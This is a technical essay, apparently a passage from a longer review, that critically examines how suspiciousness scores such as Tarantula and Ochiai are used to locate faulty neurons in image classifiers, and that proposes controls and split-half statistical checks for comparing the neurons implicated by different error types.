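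The random neurons matched the suspicious ones by layer but not by activity. With leaky ReLU, an inactive neuron's gradient is a hundredth of what it would be if the neuron were active, so the neuron contributes almost nothing to the average. A random list may contain many neurons that are inactive on a given image. Ochiai's list should contain fewer, since its formula gives higher scores to neurons that are active on a large share of the errors.

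The amount of change to the images also differed between formulas. On CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel averaged 19.4 for Tarantula and 11.6 for random neurons, on a scale of 0 to 255. Tarantula's better results could be partly due to these larger changes. This would not explain the results for Ochiai, whose average was only 7.8, or those on MNIST, where all the methods changed the images by nearly the same amount. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that the scores often find neurons with an unusually strong influence on the prediction, though this is not the same as being badly trained.

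### Exciting a path through several layers

Hashemifar and colleagues wanted to excite a whole path of suspicious neurons at once, but ordinary gradient ascent may increase the activity of these neurons in one layer while reducing it in another. Their multi-stage version works through the layers in order and changes the image after each one. Each stage is meant to increase the activity of suspicious neurons in the current layer without losing the gains from earlier layers.

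Let a₁ and a₂ be the summed outputs of the suspicious neurons in the first two layers. At the second stage, the method maximises

a₂ + (a₁ − |a₂ − a₁|) + a₂,

which equals a₂ plus twice the smaller of a₁ and a₂. If a₁ is 6 and a₂ is 4, the total is 12. Raising a₂ to 5 increases it to 15, while raising a₁ to 7 adds nothing. If the first layer is the weaker one, raising it pays more than raising the second. The formula therefore favours whichever layer lags behind.

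The multi-stage method caused many more errors than DeepFault on the CIFAR-10 networks. With Tarantula and k = 10, it reduced accuracy on the largest network to 41.19 per cent, compared with 93.00 per cent for DeepFault. Hashemifar and colleagues did not test random neurons or random paths, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the choice of neurons and how much from the strength of the method. On MNIST, where they measured the size of the changes, their images were about twice as far from the originals as DeepFault's.

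Their best-known result is a "fault detection rate" of 96.75 per cent for the multi-stage method with Tarantula, against 89.90 per cent for DeepFault with Ochiai. These figures appear to be the share of misclassified altered images that activated a path of suspicious neurons, averaged over six networks and three values of k. They do not measure how many of the altered images were misclassified. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, DeepFault with Ochiai has a detection rate of 100 per cent, but the network still classified more than 99 per cent of the altered images correctly.

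This share would link the paths to the errors only if it were higher than the share among all altered images. For the multi-stage method with Tarantula, Hashemifar and colleagues report an average of 96.92 per cent over all altered images, so the paths were no more common among the errors than among the images in general. For DeepFault with Ochiai, the average is 86.75 per cent, about three points below its detection rate. The 96.75 per cent shows that the multi-stage method is good at activating the paths it targets, but not that those paths cause errors.

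Hashemifar and colleagues make a related argument with the same flaw. They found correlations of 0.90 to 1 between these two shares across their experiments, and took them as support for the idea that activating critical paths uncovers faults. But the correlation would also be close to perfect if activating a path did not affect whether the network erred, because the two shares would then be about equal in every experiment.

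In some cases, few of the misclassified images activated a path of suspicious neurons. On the middle-sized CIFAR-10 network, the multi-stage method with Ochiai and k = 10 reduced accuracy to 20.41 per cent, but only 5.49 per cent of the misclassified images activated such a path. The pixel changes evidently caused most of these errors in some other way.

The scores for DeepFault itself also differ between the two papers. For the smallest CIFAR-10 network with k = 10, Eniser and colleagues report an accuracy of 20 per cent with Tarantula and 16 per cent with Ochiai, while the rerun by Hashemifar and colleagues gives 42.28 and 47.80 per cent. The later experiments used networks with the same layout but ordinary ReLU, and altered all 7,066 correctly classified images instead of 100. Either difference might explain some of the gap. The 89.90 per cent comes from the later rerun and uses a different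 measure, so it can't be compared with the 2019 results.

### Pushing images towards a chosen class

Rashedi and Schupp tried to control which wrong class the network would predict. They chose a target class, computed the hit spectrum only from images that truly belong to it, and excited the five neurons with the highest Ochiai scores on 9,000 CIFAR-10 images from the other nine classes. To save time and memory, they cut the network off after the one layer they scored and ran gradient ascent on the resulting sub-model. They then gave the altered images to the full network.

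| Network | Parameters in sub-model | Share of full network | Images assigned to target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V3 | 464 | 0.02% | 6.70% |
| MobileNet-V3 | 925,856 | 36.41% | 60.22% |
| SqueezeNet | 1,792 | 0.15% | 6.25% |
| SqueezeNet | 558,144 | 41.18% | 22.90% |

The larger sub-models extend deeper into the network, where neurons affect the predicted class more directly. The results for the smaller sub-models are weak. If the changes had only scrambled the images, so that the network chose among the ten classes at random, it would have assigned 10 per cent of them to the target class.

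The 60.22 per cent is far above that, but it is odd that the method works in this direction. The spectrum contains only images of the target class, so every error in it is a target image that the network misclassified. If the target is "aeroplane", high-scoring neurons tend to be active when the network misclassifies an aeroplane. Exciting them should, if anything, push images away from "aeroplane". Rashedi and Schupp nevertheless describe the scores as capturing errors in favour of the target class.

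The method may simply have found neurons that respond to the target class, since neurons active on nearly all of that class's images score fairly high under Ochiai. Rashedi and Schupp observe that some of the altered MNIST images are hardly recognisable as the original digit and look more like a zero, which was the target. This fits the explanation, and it means the network is hardly making a mistake when it labels those images as zero.

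It is also unclear which sub-models the later tests used. Rashedi and Schupp say they were roughly half the full network's size, but only about 7 per cent of images moved to the target on MobileNet-V3, whichever settings they tried. For one setting, both the percentages and the running times exactly match those of the tiny sub-models on both networks. The later tests may therefore have used the tiny sub-models, in which case they neither contradict nor replicate the 60.22 per cent.

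### Causing errors without looking for faults

Research on adversarial images shows that exciting a network's neurons can easily make it fail. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for one faint pattern that would change a network's predictions when added to almost any photograph. The pattern changed each pixel by at most 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. They adjusted it to maximize activity in all the convolutional layers, without using suspiciousness scores or any record of the network's errors.

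This changed the predicted label of 30 to 86 per cent of the images across six networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Random noise with the same limit changed only 8 to 13 per cent. The method has since improved. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, changed 81 to 96 per cent of labels on five networks, again by maximising activity without training photographs. They also note that such patterns often push many images towards the same dominant label. Rashedi and Schupp would need to rule out this effect before crediting the suspiciousness scores with steering images to a target.

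Altering images to disrupt a single channel can change most of the labels a classifier assigns. In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) trained a separate image-altering network for each of the 512 channels in one layer of VGG16, an older convolutional network. Each was trained to change its channel's output as much as possible. The most effective image-altering network changed 84.0 per cent of labels on average across 16 convolutional networks, although it had been trained only against VGG16. Nakka and Alahi chose its channel because attacking it worked well, so it is not typical of the other 511. Still, the result shows that a neuron can have a large effect on labels even if no one has linked it to the network's ordinary errors.

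### Why a new error does not explain an old one

Suppose a network gives a cat image a score of 6 for "cat" and 5 for "dog", and one neuron, whose output is 1, adds that output directly to the "dog" score. If an alteration raises the output to 3 and leaves everything else unchanged, "dog" rises to 7 and the network makes a new error. Suppose the network also misclassifies another cat image without any alteration, with 4 for "cat" and 6 for "dog", and the neuron's output on that image is 0.2. Although raising the neuron's output can cause this kind of error, the neuron did not cause this one, because "dog" would still have won by 5.8 to 4 without it.

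The neuron in this example is not necessarily faulty, since a network that recognises dogs needs neurons that raise the score for "dog". *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) presents evidence that attacks commonly work through such neurons. Successful attacks raised the activity of neurons important for the new, wrong class and lowered the activity of neurons important for the true class. An excitation test can therefore succeed even when the neurons it excites work correctly.

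Altered images may also put the network into a state that ordinary images rarely produce. In experiments for *CIFS* (2021) on a normally trained ResNet-18, natural images mostly activated channels that supported the prediction, while attacked images tended to amplify channels that counted against it. This comparison covers natural images in general, not only misclassified ones, so it doesn't prove that natural and induced errors have different causes, but it does mean that a shared cause can't be assumed. *CausAdv* (2024) similarly found that attacks tended to exploit features whose measured causal contribution was zero.

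Finally, the test doesn't isolate the suspicious neurons. Changing a pixel affects every neuron that depends on it, so an image altered to excite ten neurons may also change the outputs of hundreds of others. If the network then misclassifies the image, the ten neurons may have contributed little to the error.

### A better control

A fairer test would compare each suspicious neuron with a low-scoring neuron in the same layer that is active equally often. Neuron A in the earlier example was active on 590 images, made up of 350 of the 700 classified correctly and 240 of the 300 misclassified. A good control would also be active on 590 images, but on 59 per cent of each group (413 correct and 177 misclassified). Its activity would then have no association with errors, and its Tarantula score would be 0.5. If exciting the control did as much damage as exciting A, the score would give no information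 about the damage beyond that given by the layer and activity level.

The two alterations should also change the pixels by the same amount and raise the neurons by similar amounts relative to their usual range, without going beyond the outputs seen on natural errors. For lists of several neurons, the controls' gradients should be about as similar to each other as the suspicious neurons' gradients are. Otherwise, averaging the gradients would again put the controls at a disadvantage.

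Recording which wrong class the network predicts would also help. If the scores came from cats misclassified as dogs, exciting the suspicious neurons on correctly classified cats should produce "dog" more often than exciting the controls does. Eniser and colleagues report only accuracy and loss, so a cat misclassified as a lorry counts as much in support of their method as one misclassified as a dog.

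Even a clearly stronger effect than such controls produce would apply only to images that the network originally classified correctly. Testing whether a neuron caused an existing error requires lowering its output on the misclassified image and checking whether the network then classifies the image correctly.

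## Why different errors can implicate different neurons

A hit spectrum records a neuron's activity over a particular set of errors. Changing that set can change which neurons rank highest, even if the network, formula and activity threshold stay the same. The five-line program did not have this problem, but an image classifier's errors may have little in common.

### Which errors to count

Eniser and colleagues group errors by the true class of the image, as Rashedi and Schupp do in their class-dependent spectrum. Researchers can also group errors in other ways to answer different questions.

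| Error set | Example | Which neurons tend to be active when... |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | Every misclassified test image | the network is wrong about anything? |
| One true class | Cats taken for anything else | the network fails to recognise a cat? |
| One predicted class | Anything wrongly labelled "dog" | the network wrongly answers "dog"? |
| One error type | Cats taken for dogs | the network makes this particular mistake? |
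| A cluster of similar failures | Animals in poor light, whatever the wrong answer | the network fails under this condition? |
| A single image | One cat taken for a dog | the network gets this image wrong? |

Narrower sets of errors can be used to answer more precise questions, but they contain fewer images. Ten classes give 90 error types, so the roughly 2,400 to 3,000 errors of each CIFAR-10 network in *DeepFault* average about 30 per type, and some types will have far fewer. ImageNet has 999,000 possible error types but only 50,000 validation images, so nearly all of the types contain no images.

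When the scores are computed from a single misclassified image, *af* is 1 for every neuron active on that image and 0 for the rest. All four formulas therefore rank the active neurons only by how rarely they are active on correctly classified images. A neuron that responds to an odd background may rank first even if it did not affect the prediction.

Explanations of single errors therefore draw on other information, such as what each neuron usually responds to. *A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) explains one misclassified picture of a bird by checking which of the network's five most important on/off units were on. Three were on, and the bird seemed to have matching features, such as a stout bill and yellow plumage. This explanation is plausible, but nobody switched the three units off to see whether the answer changed.

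### A pooled ranking can hide both error types

Suppose a network classifies 700 images correctly and makes 100 errors of each of two types, such as cats taken for dogs (type 1) and lorries taken for cars (type 2). Three of its neurons are active on these numbers of images:

| Neuron | Type 1 errors | Type 2 errors | Correct images |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 10 | 140 |
| Y | 10 | 90 | 140 |
| Z | 65 | 65 | 175 |

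Their scores depend on whether the calculation covers one type or both:

| Neuron | Tarantula, type 1 | Tarantula, type 2 | Tarantula, pooled | Ochiai, type 1 | Ochiai, type 2 | Ochiai, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.818 | 0.333 | 0.714 | 0.593 | 0.082 | 0.456 |
| Y | 0.333 | 0.818 | 0.714 | 0.082 | 0.593 | 0.456 |
| Z | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.420 | 0.420 | 0.526 |

Z ranks first in the pooled calculation under both formulas, but for neither error type alone. X is active on 90 per cent of the type 1 errors but only 50 per cent of all errors, so pooling removes much of its lead. Z is equally active on both types, so pooling does not reduce the share of errors on which it is active.

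Z might be a weakness that contributes to both mistakes, which would make it a useful finding, or it might be somewhat more active on difficult images of any kind. Someone who sees only the pooled ranking can't tell which, and would also miss that X and Y separate the two error types almost perfectly.

The pooled ranking also depends on how common each error type is. If 130 of the 200 errors were of type 1 and 70 of type 2, and each neuron were still active on the same share of each type, X would rank first under both formulas (0.756 for Tarantula and 0.540 for Ochiai). A test set with more cats could cause this without any change to the network. Grouping errors by true class does not solve the problem, because each group still mixes several error types.

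### Where the differences come from

The lists of suspicious neurons for two error types should differ mostly in the late layers. Channels that detect edges are active on almost every photograph, so their counts will be similar for every error type. Later channels can be specific to certain classes. For example, *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) shows one that responds to dogs' eyes. Such a channel is more likely to be active when an error involves dogs.

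A network also seems more likely to confuse classes that use similar neurons. *Architecture Disentanglement for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) identifies a sub-network for each class and reports that misclassified images tended to be assigned to classes whose sub-networks resembled that of the correct class. The sub-networks most similar to that of the bulbul, a songbird, were those of the coucal, robin and jay. Errors on bulbuls and lorries would then involve largely different parts of the network.

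The reasons for confusion vary too. In *Causal Explanations of Image Misclassifications* (2020), all six network architectures confused cats and dogs in both directions, but they mistook frogs for cats more often than cats for frogs. *Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) describes two common kinds of error in a classifier that works differently from a convolutional network. The first is confusion between look-alikes, such as hens and cocks. The second occurs when a photograph contains several objects. For example, an image labelled "modem" also showed a laptop, and the classifier predicted "laptop". A neuron that detects laptops would be working correctly if it responded to that image.

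Sometimes the label is wrong. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) notes that the test sets of CIFAR, ImageNet and MNIST contain incorrect labels and images with several objects but only one label. If a photograph of a dog is labelled "cat" and the network predicts "dog", every active dog detector gets another count in *af*, although nothing in the network needs fixing. Such images can distort narrow error sets more, because five of them make up 0.2 per cent of 2,500 errors but 17 per cent of an error type with 30 images.

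### Suspicious neurons that only detect the predicted class

When a network mistakes a cat for a dog, the neurons that detect dogs are probably active, so they may get high suspiciousness scores for this error type even if they work correctly.

Suppose a network classifies 70 images of each of ten classes correctly and takes 50 cats for dogs. Neurons D and E are active on these numbers of images:

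| Neuron | Cats taken for dogs (50) | Correct dogs (70) | Correct cats (70) | Other correct images (560) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 45 | 66 | 4 | 30 |
| E | 45 | 7 | 4 | 89 |

Neurons D and E are both active on 45 errors and 100 correct images, so they have the same hit spectrum and the same score under any formula (0.863 for Tarantula). But D is an ordinary dog detector, active on 94 per cent of the dogs that the network recognises. E is active on only 10 per cent of them, so it must respond to something else that the misclassified cats have in common, perhaps a type of background.

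Each suspicious neuron's activity on the errors should be compared with its activity on correctly classified dogs. One way is to recompute the score with those dogs as the only correct images. D's Tarantula score then falls to 0.488, while E's rises to 0.900. With correctly classified cats as the only correct images, both neurons score 0.940. The class-by-class calculation in *DeepFault* compares misclassified cats with correctly classified cats, so it can't filter out dog detectors.

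Some evidence suggests that this confound is common. Dong, Su and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples*, studied a neuron in the network VGG-16 that responded to birds' heads in ordinary photographs. On adversarial images, it failed to respond to real birds and responded to other objects, most of which the network misclassified as birds. Across the convolutional layers of three networks, the more specific a neuron was to certain classes, the more its activity on these images followed the predicted class instead of the content. However, Dong and colleagues altered each image to push it towards classes that the networks considered very unlikely, and a natural confusion between cats and dogs is much less extreme.

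The evidence is thinner for natural errors. *Improving Compositionality of Neural Networks by Decoding Representations to Inputs* (2021) uses networks whose internal activity can be decoded into pictures. In randomly chosen examples, the decoded pictures of misclassified items changed layer by layer into the wrong class, so that a dress became a shirt. Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, traced how a ResNet-50 network misclassified a tiger cat as a boxer dog. They followed patterns of activity across many channels, not single neurons, and found two competing routes. One led from the lower half of the image to "tiger cat", and the other led from a boxer-like feature in the upper part to "boxer".

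Cats misclassified as dogs need not produce exactly the same activity as correctly classified dogs. In *Coloring the Black Box* (2019), a handwritten 4 that a network classified as a 2 produced a weak pattern between those typical of the two digits. *Characterising representation dynamics in recurrent neural networks for object recognition* (2023) also reports that misclassified images kept traces of their correct class. A dog detector might therefore be active on 60 per cent of the misclassified cats, 94 per cent of real dogs and hardly any other cats. Neurons that are clearly more active on the errors than on both correctly classified cats and correctly classified dogs deserve a closer look. Since a neuron can be active on two groups of images but respond much more strongly to one, the check should compare the strength of its output as well as how often it is active.

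A neuron that fails this check, as D does, may still be part of the chain that produced the error.

The confound also affects comparisons between error types. Misclassifying frogs as cats and misclassifying dogs as cats may involve some of the same suspicious neurons just because the predicted class is "cat" in both cases. Misclassifying cats as dogs and misclassifying dogs as cats may have very few suspicious neurons in common, even if both errors occur because the classifier can't tell the two animals apart.

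### Predicting confusions from neuron activity

If a network confuses two classes because it processes them alike, both classes should activate its neurons in similar ways. Tian, Zhong and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Testing DNN Image Classifiers for Confusion & Bias Errors* with a tool called DeepInspect. For each class, DeepInspect takes the images that the network assigns to it and calculates the share on which each neuron's activation exceeds 0.5. For three neurons, these shares might be 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for "cat", 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 for "dog", and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 for "lorry". The tool then computes the distance between two classes as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their shares. The distance is 0.24 between cats and dogs and 1.28 between cats and lorries, so the network should be more likely to confuse cats with dogs than with lorries.

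Classes separated by shorter distances tended to be confused more often. The rank correlation was −0.86 for a small CIFAR-10 network and −0.55 for a network trained on COCO, a collection of photographs that each show several labelled objects. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the network confused 39 of the 49 closest pairs unusually often, compared with 2 of 49 random pairs. The method did worse on ImageNet, where only 21.5 per cent of the closest 1 per cent of pairs were real confusions. Comparing the weights of the last layer instead of activity counts raised this to 31.9 per cent.

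The activity threshold also affected how many confused pairs DeepInspect found. On COCO, lowering the threshold from 0.40 to 0.25 reduced the share from 84 to 20 per cent.

The method itself produces part of the relationship. DeepInspect groups images by predicted class, so the "dog" group includes cats that the network misclassified as dogs. If 15 per cent of each group belonged to the other class, and these images activated neurons in the same way as other images of their true class, the mixing alone would reduce the distance between cats and dogs by 30 per cent.

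DeepInspect also reduces each pair of classes to a single distance. Cats may be close to dogs because of one set of neurons and birds close to deer because of another, but the distances do not show which neurons are responsible. They support the idea that confusions reflect how a network represents whole classes, which makes a few defective neurons a less likely explanation.

### Grouping failures by cause

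Even a single type of error may have several causes. *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2020) introduces HUDD, a method that groups errors without directly using their predicted labels. For each misclassified image, HUDD computes every neuron's relevance to the output with layer-wise relevance propagation, which NP-SBFL also uses. It then starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges similar groups. HUDD does this for each layer and keeps the layer with the most compact groups.

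One of their networks classified a driver's gaze into eight directions, with no class for looking straight ahead. HUDD put eyes looking straight ahead into one cluster, although the network had labelled some of them "top centre" and others "top left", so the same cause had produced different wrong labels. Another cluster also contained eyes wrongly labelled "top centre", but the cause there was a gaze close to the boundary with "top right".

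Because a simulator had generated the images, Fahmy and colleagues could check what the images in a cluster had in common. They looked for a known risk factor, such as a nearly closed eye, that varied at most half as much within the cluster as among all errors and whose average was close to a risky value. They found one in 87 per cent of the clusters for gaze, 88 per cent for head position and 57 per cent for drowsiness. The test for closeness was lenient. For gaze, the average angle only had to be within a quarter of a class's width of either boundary, which is true of half of all angles.

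In *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches*, a later and stricter test, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2024) created failures with known causes, such as poor lighting, and compared 99 ways of clustering them. With the best methods, an average of 94.3 per cent of the images in a cluster shared the same cause, and the clusters covered 96.7 per cent of all causes.

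The best method described the images with features from a separate, pre-trained network rather than with the relevance of neurons in the failing network. Failures evidently fall into groups recognisable from the images themselves, but this does not show whether each group has its own responsible neurons.

Clusters from a separate network are also better for testing suspiciousness scores. HUDD groups images by which neurons were relevant to them, so if the same neurons scored high throughout a cluster, that would be partly a result of the grouping.

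### The influence of the first layers

Some differences between errors may come from a network's starting weights rather than from the images. In *Randomness of Low-Layer Parameters Determines Confusing Samples in Terms of Interaction Representations*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) studied how networks combine parts of an image by hiding patches in many combinations to find which groups affected the score for the correct class. Some effects depended on only one or two patches, while more complex ones appeared only when many patches were visible together. The complex effects often cancelled each other out and rarely carried over from training images to test images. Zhang and colleagues call an image "confusing" if the network relies heavily on these complex effects.

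They then trained pairs of ResNet-56 networks on CIFAR-10. When two networks had different weights in the first nine convolutional layers, the confusing images differed, even with the same training data and the same starting weights in the other 47 layers. When the first nine layers were the same and the later ones started differently, the confusing images were similar. Sharing just the first layer was enough to make the confusing images similar, even when the two networks were trained on different sets of 1,000 images.

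Zhang and colleagues found that confusing images overlapped considerably with those with the highest loss, but the networks classified some confusing images correctly and with high confidence. They also took the shared layers from networks they had already trained, so the experiment does not separate the effect of random starting weights from the effect of what those layers had learned.

Their result is compatible with the recurring confusions that Tian and colleagues found. DeepInspect flagged cats and dogs, birds and deer, and cars and lorries in all three of their CIFAR-10 networks, and Tian and colleagues attribute these confusions to the training data. Two networks may both confuse cats with dogs but fail on different cats, so the same error type would consist of different images in each network. This is another reason the suspicious neurons might differ.

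If the first layers help decide which images are difficult, high scores in the late layers may mark symptoms of the problem rather than its cause. It is also unclear whether errors can be used to find the right layers. Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, ranked seven groups of layers in a ResNet-18 by their gradients on misclassified images, then retrained every possible combination of three. The combination the ranking favoured came 11th out of 35, and a random choice would do at least that well 31 per cent of the time. The ranking was still somewhat informative, since combinations that included the top-ranked group eliminated 6.2 errors on average, while those without it added 1.4.

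## Measuring whether the suspicious neurons stay the same

To check whether the same neurons are suspicious for two kinds of error, a researcher can list the suspicious neurons for each kind and count how many appear on both lists. The count means little by itself, because two lists can share neurons by chance or differ only because each is based on a few dozen images.

### A separate list for each pair of classes

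Duran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *What to Blame?*, asked how finely to divide a network's errors before looking for the neurons behind them. Rashedi and Schupp describe this method as a variant of DeepFault that also considers pairs of source and target classes. The source is the true class and the target is the wrong class the network predicts, so each pair is one error type. The method makes separate lists of suspicious neurons for cats mistaken for dogs and cats mistaken for frogs, whereas DeepFault makes one list for all misclassified cats.

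Ten classes give 90 such lists instead of 10, and 4,005 ways to compare two of them. The comparisons fall into five groups, and a large overlap would suggest something different in each:

| Relation between the two error types | Example | Comparisons | What a large overlap might reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same true class | Cat taken for dog, cat taken for frog | 360 | Trouble recognising cats |
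| Same predicted class | Cat taken for dog, horse taken for dog | 360 | Neurons that detect dogs |
| Reversed | Cat taken for dog, dog taken for cat | 45 | Poor separation of cats and dogs |
| Predicted class of one is true class of the other | Cat taken for dog, dog taken for horse | 720 | Neurons that detect dogs |
| No class in common | Cat taken for dog, lorry taken for car | 2,520 | Neurons active on difficult images of any kind |

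The last group makes up 63 per cent of the 4,005 comparisons, so an average over all of them would mostly reflect that group. The average could be close to zero even if the two types in every reversed pair shared most of their neurons.

### Three measures of agreement

The simplest measure is the number of neurons that appear in both top-k lists. The Jaccard index divides this number by the number of different neurons across the two lists. If two lists of 10 share 4 neurons, they contain 16 different neurons, and the index is 4/16 = 0.25. The index is 0 for lists with nothing in common and 1 for identical lists. When lists partly overlap, it is lower than the fraction of each list that is shared. For example, two lists of 50 that have half their neurons in common have an index of 25/75 ≈ 0.33.

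Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, use the same index to compare methods that look for neurons linked to linguistic properties, such as being a noun. The index ignores the order of each method's list of neurons, so sharing the first neuron counts as much as sharing the fiftieth. They add a second measure that accounts for order.

Rank correlation compares the order of all the neurons. Spearman's version is

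ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)),

where n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between a neuron's ranks in the two orderings. It equals 1 when the orderings are the same, is close to 0 when they are unrelated and equals −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

Two error types can have a high rank correlation even if their most suspicious neurons differ. For example, if they rank the 512 neurons of a layer identically, except that places 1 to 50 and places 51 to 100 are swapped as blocks, their top-50 lists have no neuron in common, yet ρ is 0.99. Conversely, if the top 50 are the same and in the same order but the other 462 are in random order, ρ is only about 0.27.

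Fan and colleagues consider only the top of each ranking because the order further down may be noise from neurons unrelated to the property. They also point out that rank correlation assumes both rankings contain the same elements, so it can't be applied directly to two top-k lists with different members.

Dead neurons cause another problem for rank correlation, because they tie for last place whatever the error type. If 200 of the 512 neurons are dead and the other 312 are ranked in unrelated orders for two error types, ρ is still about 0.76. Anyone who uses rank correlation should remove the dead neurons first.

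### How much two random lists share

Two lists of k neurons drawn at random from the same n share k²/n neurons on average, because each neuron on the second list has a k/n chance of also being on the first. The corresponding Jaccard index is about k / (2n − k). The last column of the table gives a range that contains at least 95 per cent of random pairs.

| Neurons to choose from (n) | Length of list (k) | Expected number shared | Jaccard index | Usual range of number shared |
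|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 0 to 2 |
| 512 | 50 | 4.9 | 0.05 | 1 to 9 |
| 128 | 50 | 19.5 | 0.24 | 14 to 25 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.33 | 3 to 7 |

Sharing 19 of 50 neurons is far more than chance would produce in a layer of 512, but about what chance would produce in a layer of 128. The first row matches the MNIST network with eight hidden layers in *DeepFault*, and the last matches the smallest layers from which Hashemifar and colleagues selected 10 neurons.

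Fan and colleagues compared random selections of 10, 30 and 50 neurons, from layers of 768, with their other lists. The average Jaccard index was 0.021, close to the 0.020 that the formula predicts.

The right n is the number of neurons that could realistically have been selected. If 200 neurons in a layer of 512 are dead, n is 312, and the expected overlap between two random lists of 50 rises from 4.9 to 8.0 neurons. Layers also matter when a method ranks a whole network at once. For example, if a network has one layer of 384 neurons and one of 128, and two lists each take 10 neurons from the first and 40 from the second, random lists with the same division would share about 10²/384 + 40²/128 = 12.8 neurons. Someone who ignored the layers would expect 4.9 and might attribute the other eight to a common cause.

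Even a baseline adjusted for layers is likely to be too low for suspiciousness scores. Under Ochiai, for instance, always-active neurons may appear on many lists. Also, if both lists use the same correctly classified images, every neuron has the same *as* in both calculations, so a neuron that happened to be active on unusually few of those images gets a higher Tarantula score both times. Giving each list its own random half of the correctly classified images removes this second effect.

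A more realistic baseline is the average overlap measured between error types with no class in common. If cats misclassified as dogs share 15 suspicious neurons with lorries misclassified as cars, then sharing 16 with dogs misclassified as cats does not suggest a special weakness in telling cats from dogs.

### Noise from small error sets

Lists can also differ by chance. A neuron that is active on half of all cats misclassified as dogs may be active on more or less than half of the cats in a sample. The standard error, roughly the typical gap between the sample share and the true share, is √(p × (1 − p) / m), where p is the true share and m is the number of misclassified images. For p = 0.5, it is 0.11 with 20 images and 0.02 with 500. The CIFAR-10 networks in *DeepFault* average about 30 images per type of error, which gives a standard error of 0.09.

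Errors of this size can reverse the order of two neurons. Suppose one neuron is active on 60 per cent of misclassifications of a certain type and another on 50 per cent, independently of each other. In a sample of 20 misclassifications, the second will look more suspicious about one time in four. With 500, this happens less than once in a thousand samples.

Picking the highest scores makes the problem worse, because it favours neurons that scored high by chance. If 512 neurons were each active on exactly half of all errors, independently of one another, none would be more suspicious than the rest. But in a sample of 20 errors, the top 50 would typically all be active on at least 65 per cent of them, which looks like a pattern. Another 20 errors would produce an equally convincing list, and the two lists would share about five neurons, as two random lists would.

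Most networks lie somewhere between this extreme and perfect stability. Suppose the true shares of 512 neurons are spread around 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a researcher ranks the neurons by their activity on the errors alone. Two separate samples of the same error type would then share roughly these numbers of neurons in the top 50:

| Errors in each sample | Neurons shared | Jaccard index |
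|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 39 | 0.64 |

The network and the type of error are the same in both rows. Two samples of 20 cats taken for dogs would share no more than 14 suspicious neurons. Finding 14 shared neurons between 20 cats taken for dogs and 20 lorries taken for cars is therefore not evidence that the two mistakes have mostly different causes.

Some error types are large enough to avoid the worst of this. *Arachne* (2019), which presents a way to repair networks by changing a few weights, lists 517 birds misclassified as deer and 347 dogs misclassified as cats among the most frequent mistakes of a CIFAR-10 network. Half of the smaller group still gives a standard error of about 0.04. Most of the 90 error types in a typical network will be much smaller, so a study must either include noisy lists for many of them or leave those types out.

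### The split-half check

A researcher can measure sampling noise by randomly splitting the images from one error type into two halves, listing the suspicious neurons for each half and counting the neurons that appear on both lists. Both halves contain the same kind of mistake, so their lists should differ only because of sampling. Repeating the split a few hundred times and averaging the counts gives a stable estimate. The researcher does the same for the second error type, then compares lists from halves of one type with lists from halves of the other.

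The comparison between types also has to use halves. A list from 100 errors is less noisy than a list from 50, so comparing full error sets would overstate the similarity between types relative to the similarity between halves of the same type. If one type has more errors than the other, the researcher should draw equally large samples from both.

Here are three possible results for lists of 50 neurons from a layer of 512, where random lists would share about five:

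| Shared by two halves of type 1 | Shared by two halves of type 2 | Shared by a half of each type | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 36 | 12 | The error types implicate largely different neurons |
| 14 | 13 | 12 | The lists are too noisy to tell |
| 38 | 36 | 35 | The error types implicate largely the same neurons |

The overlap between types is 12 in both of the first two rows, but it means something different in each, which is clear only from the other columns. In the second row, the two types might have exactly the same suspicious neurons or quite different ones, and finding out requires collecting more errors.

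A related check uses all the errors instead of half of them. Suppose there are 100 errors of each type. The researcher mixes all 200, splits them at random into two groups of 100, and counts the neurons that the groups' lists share. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how much two lists would overlap if the error type made no difference. If the real lists share fewer neurons than 990 of the shuffled pairs do, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Making many comparisons at once requires a correction, because about 200 of 4,005 comparisons would fall into the lowest 5 per cent even if error types made no difference.

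Both checks assume that the images are independent. If several are frames from one video, or near-identical photographs of the same cat, they should go into the same half. Otherwise the halves will agree partly because they contain the same scene.

An error type can have several causes even when the two halves agree closely. If some cats are mistaken for dogs because of poor light and others because of a pointed muzzle, each random half will contain both kinds of image. Both halves then produce the same list, and a neuron that ranks first only because the causes are pooled, like Z in the earlier example, can rank first in both. Splitting the errors by a suspected cause, such as lighting, and comparing the result with random splits would show whether the mixture matters.

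### What else must stay the same

Two lists of suspicious neurons can differ because they were computed differently, even if the errors don't explain the difference. Tarantula and Ochiai produce different lists from the same errors, so both lists in each comparison need the same formula and activity threshold. A careful study would repeat the comparison at several thresholds and with more than one formula to see whether the difference between error types remains.

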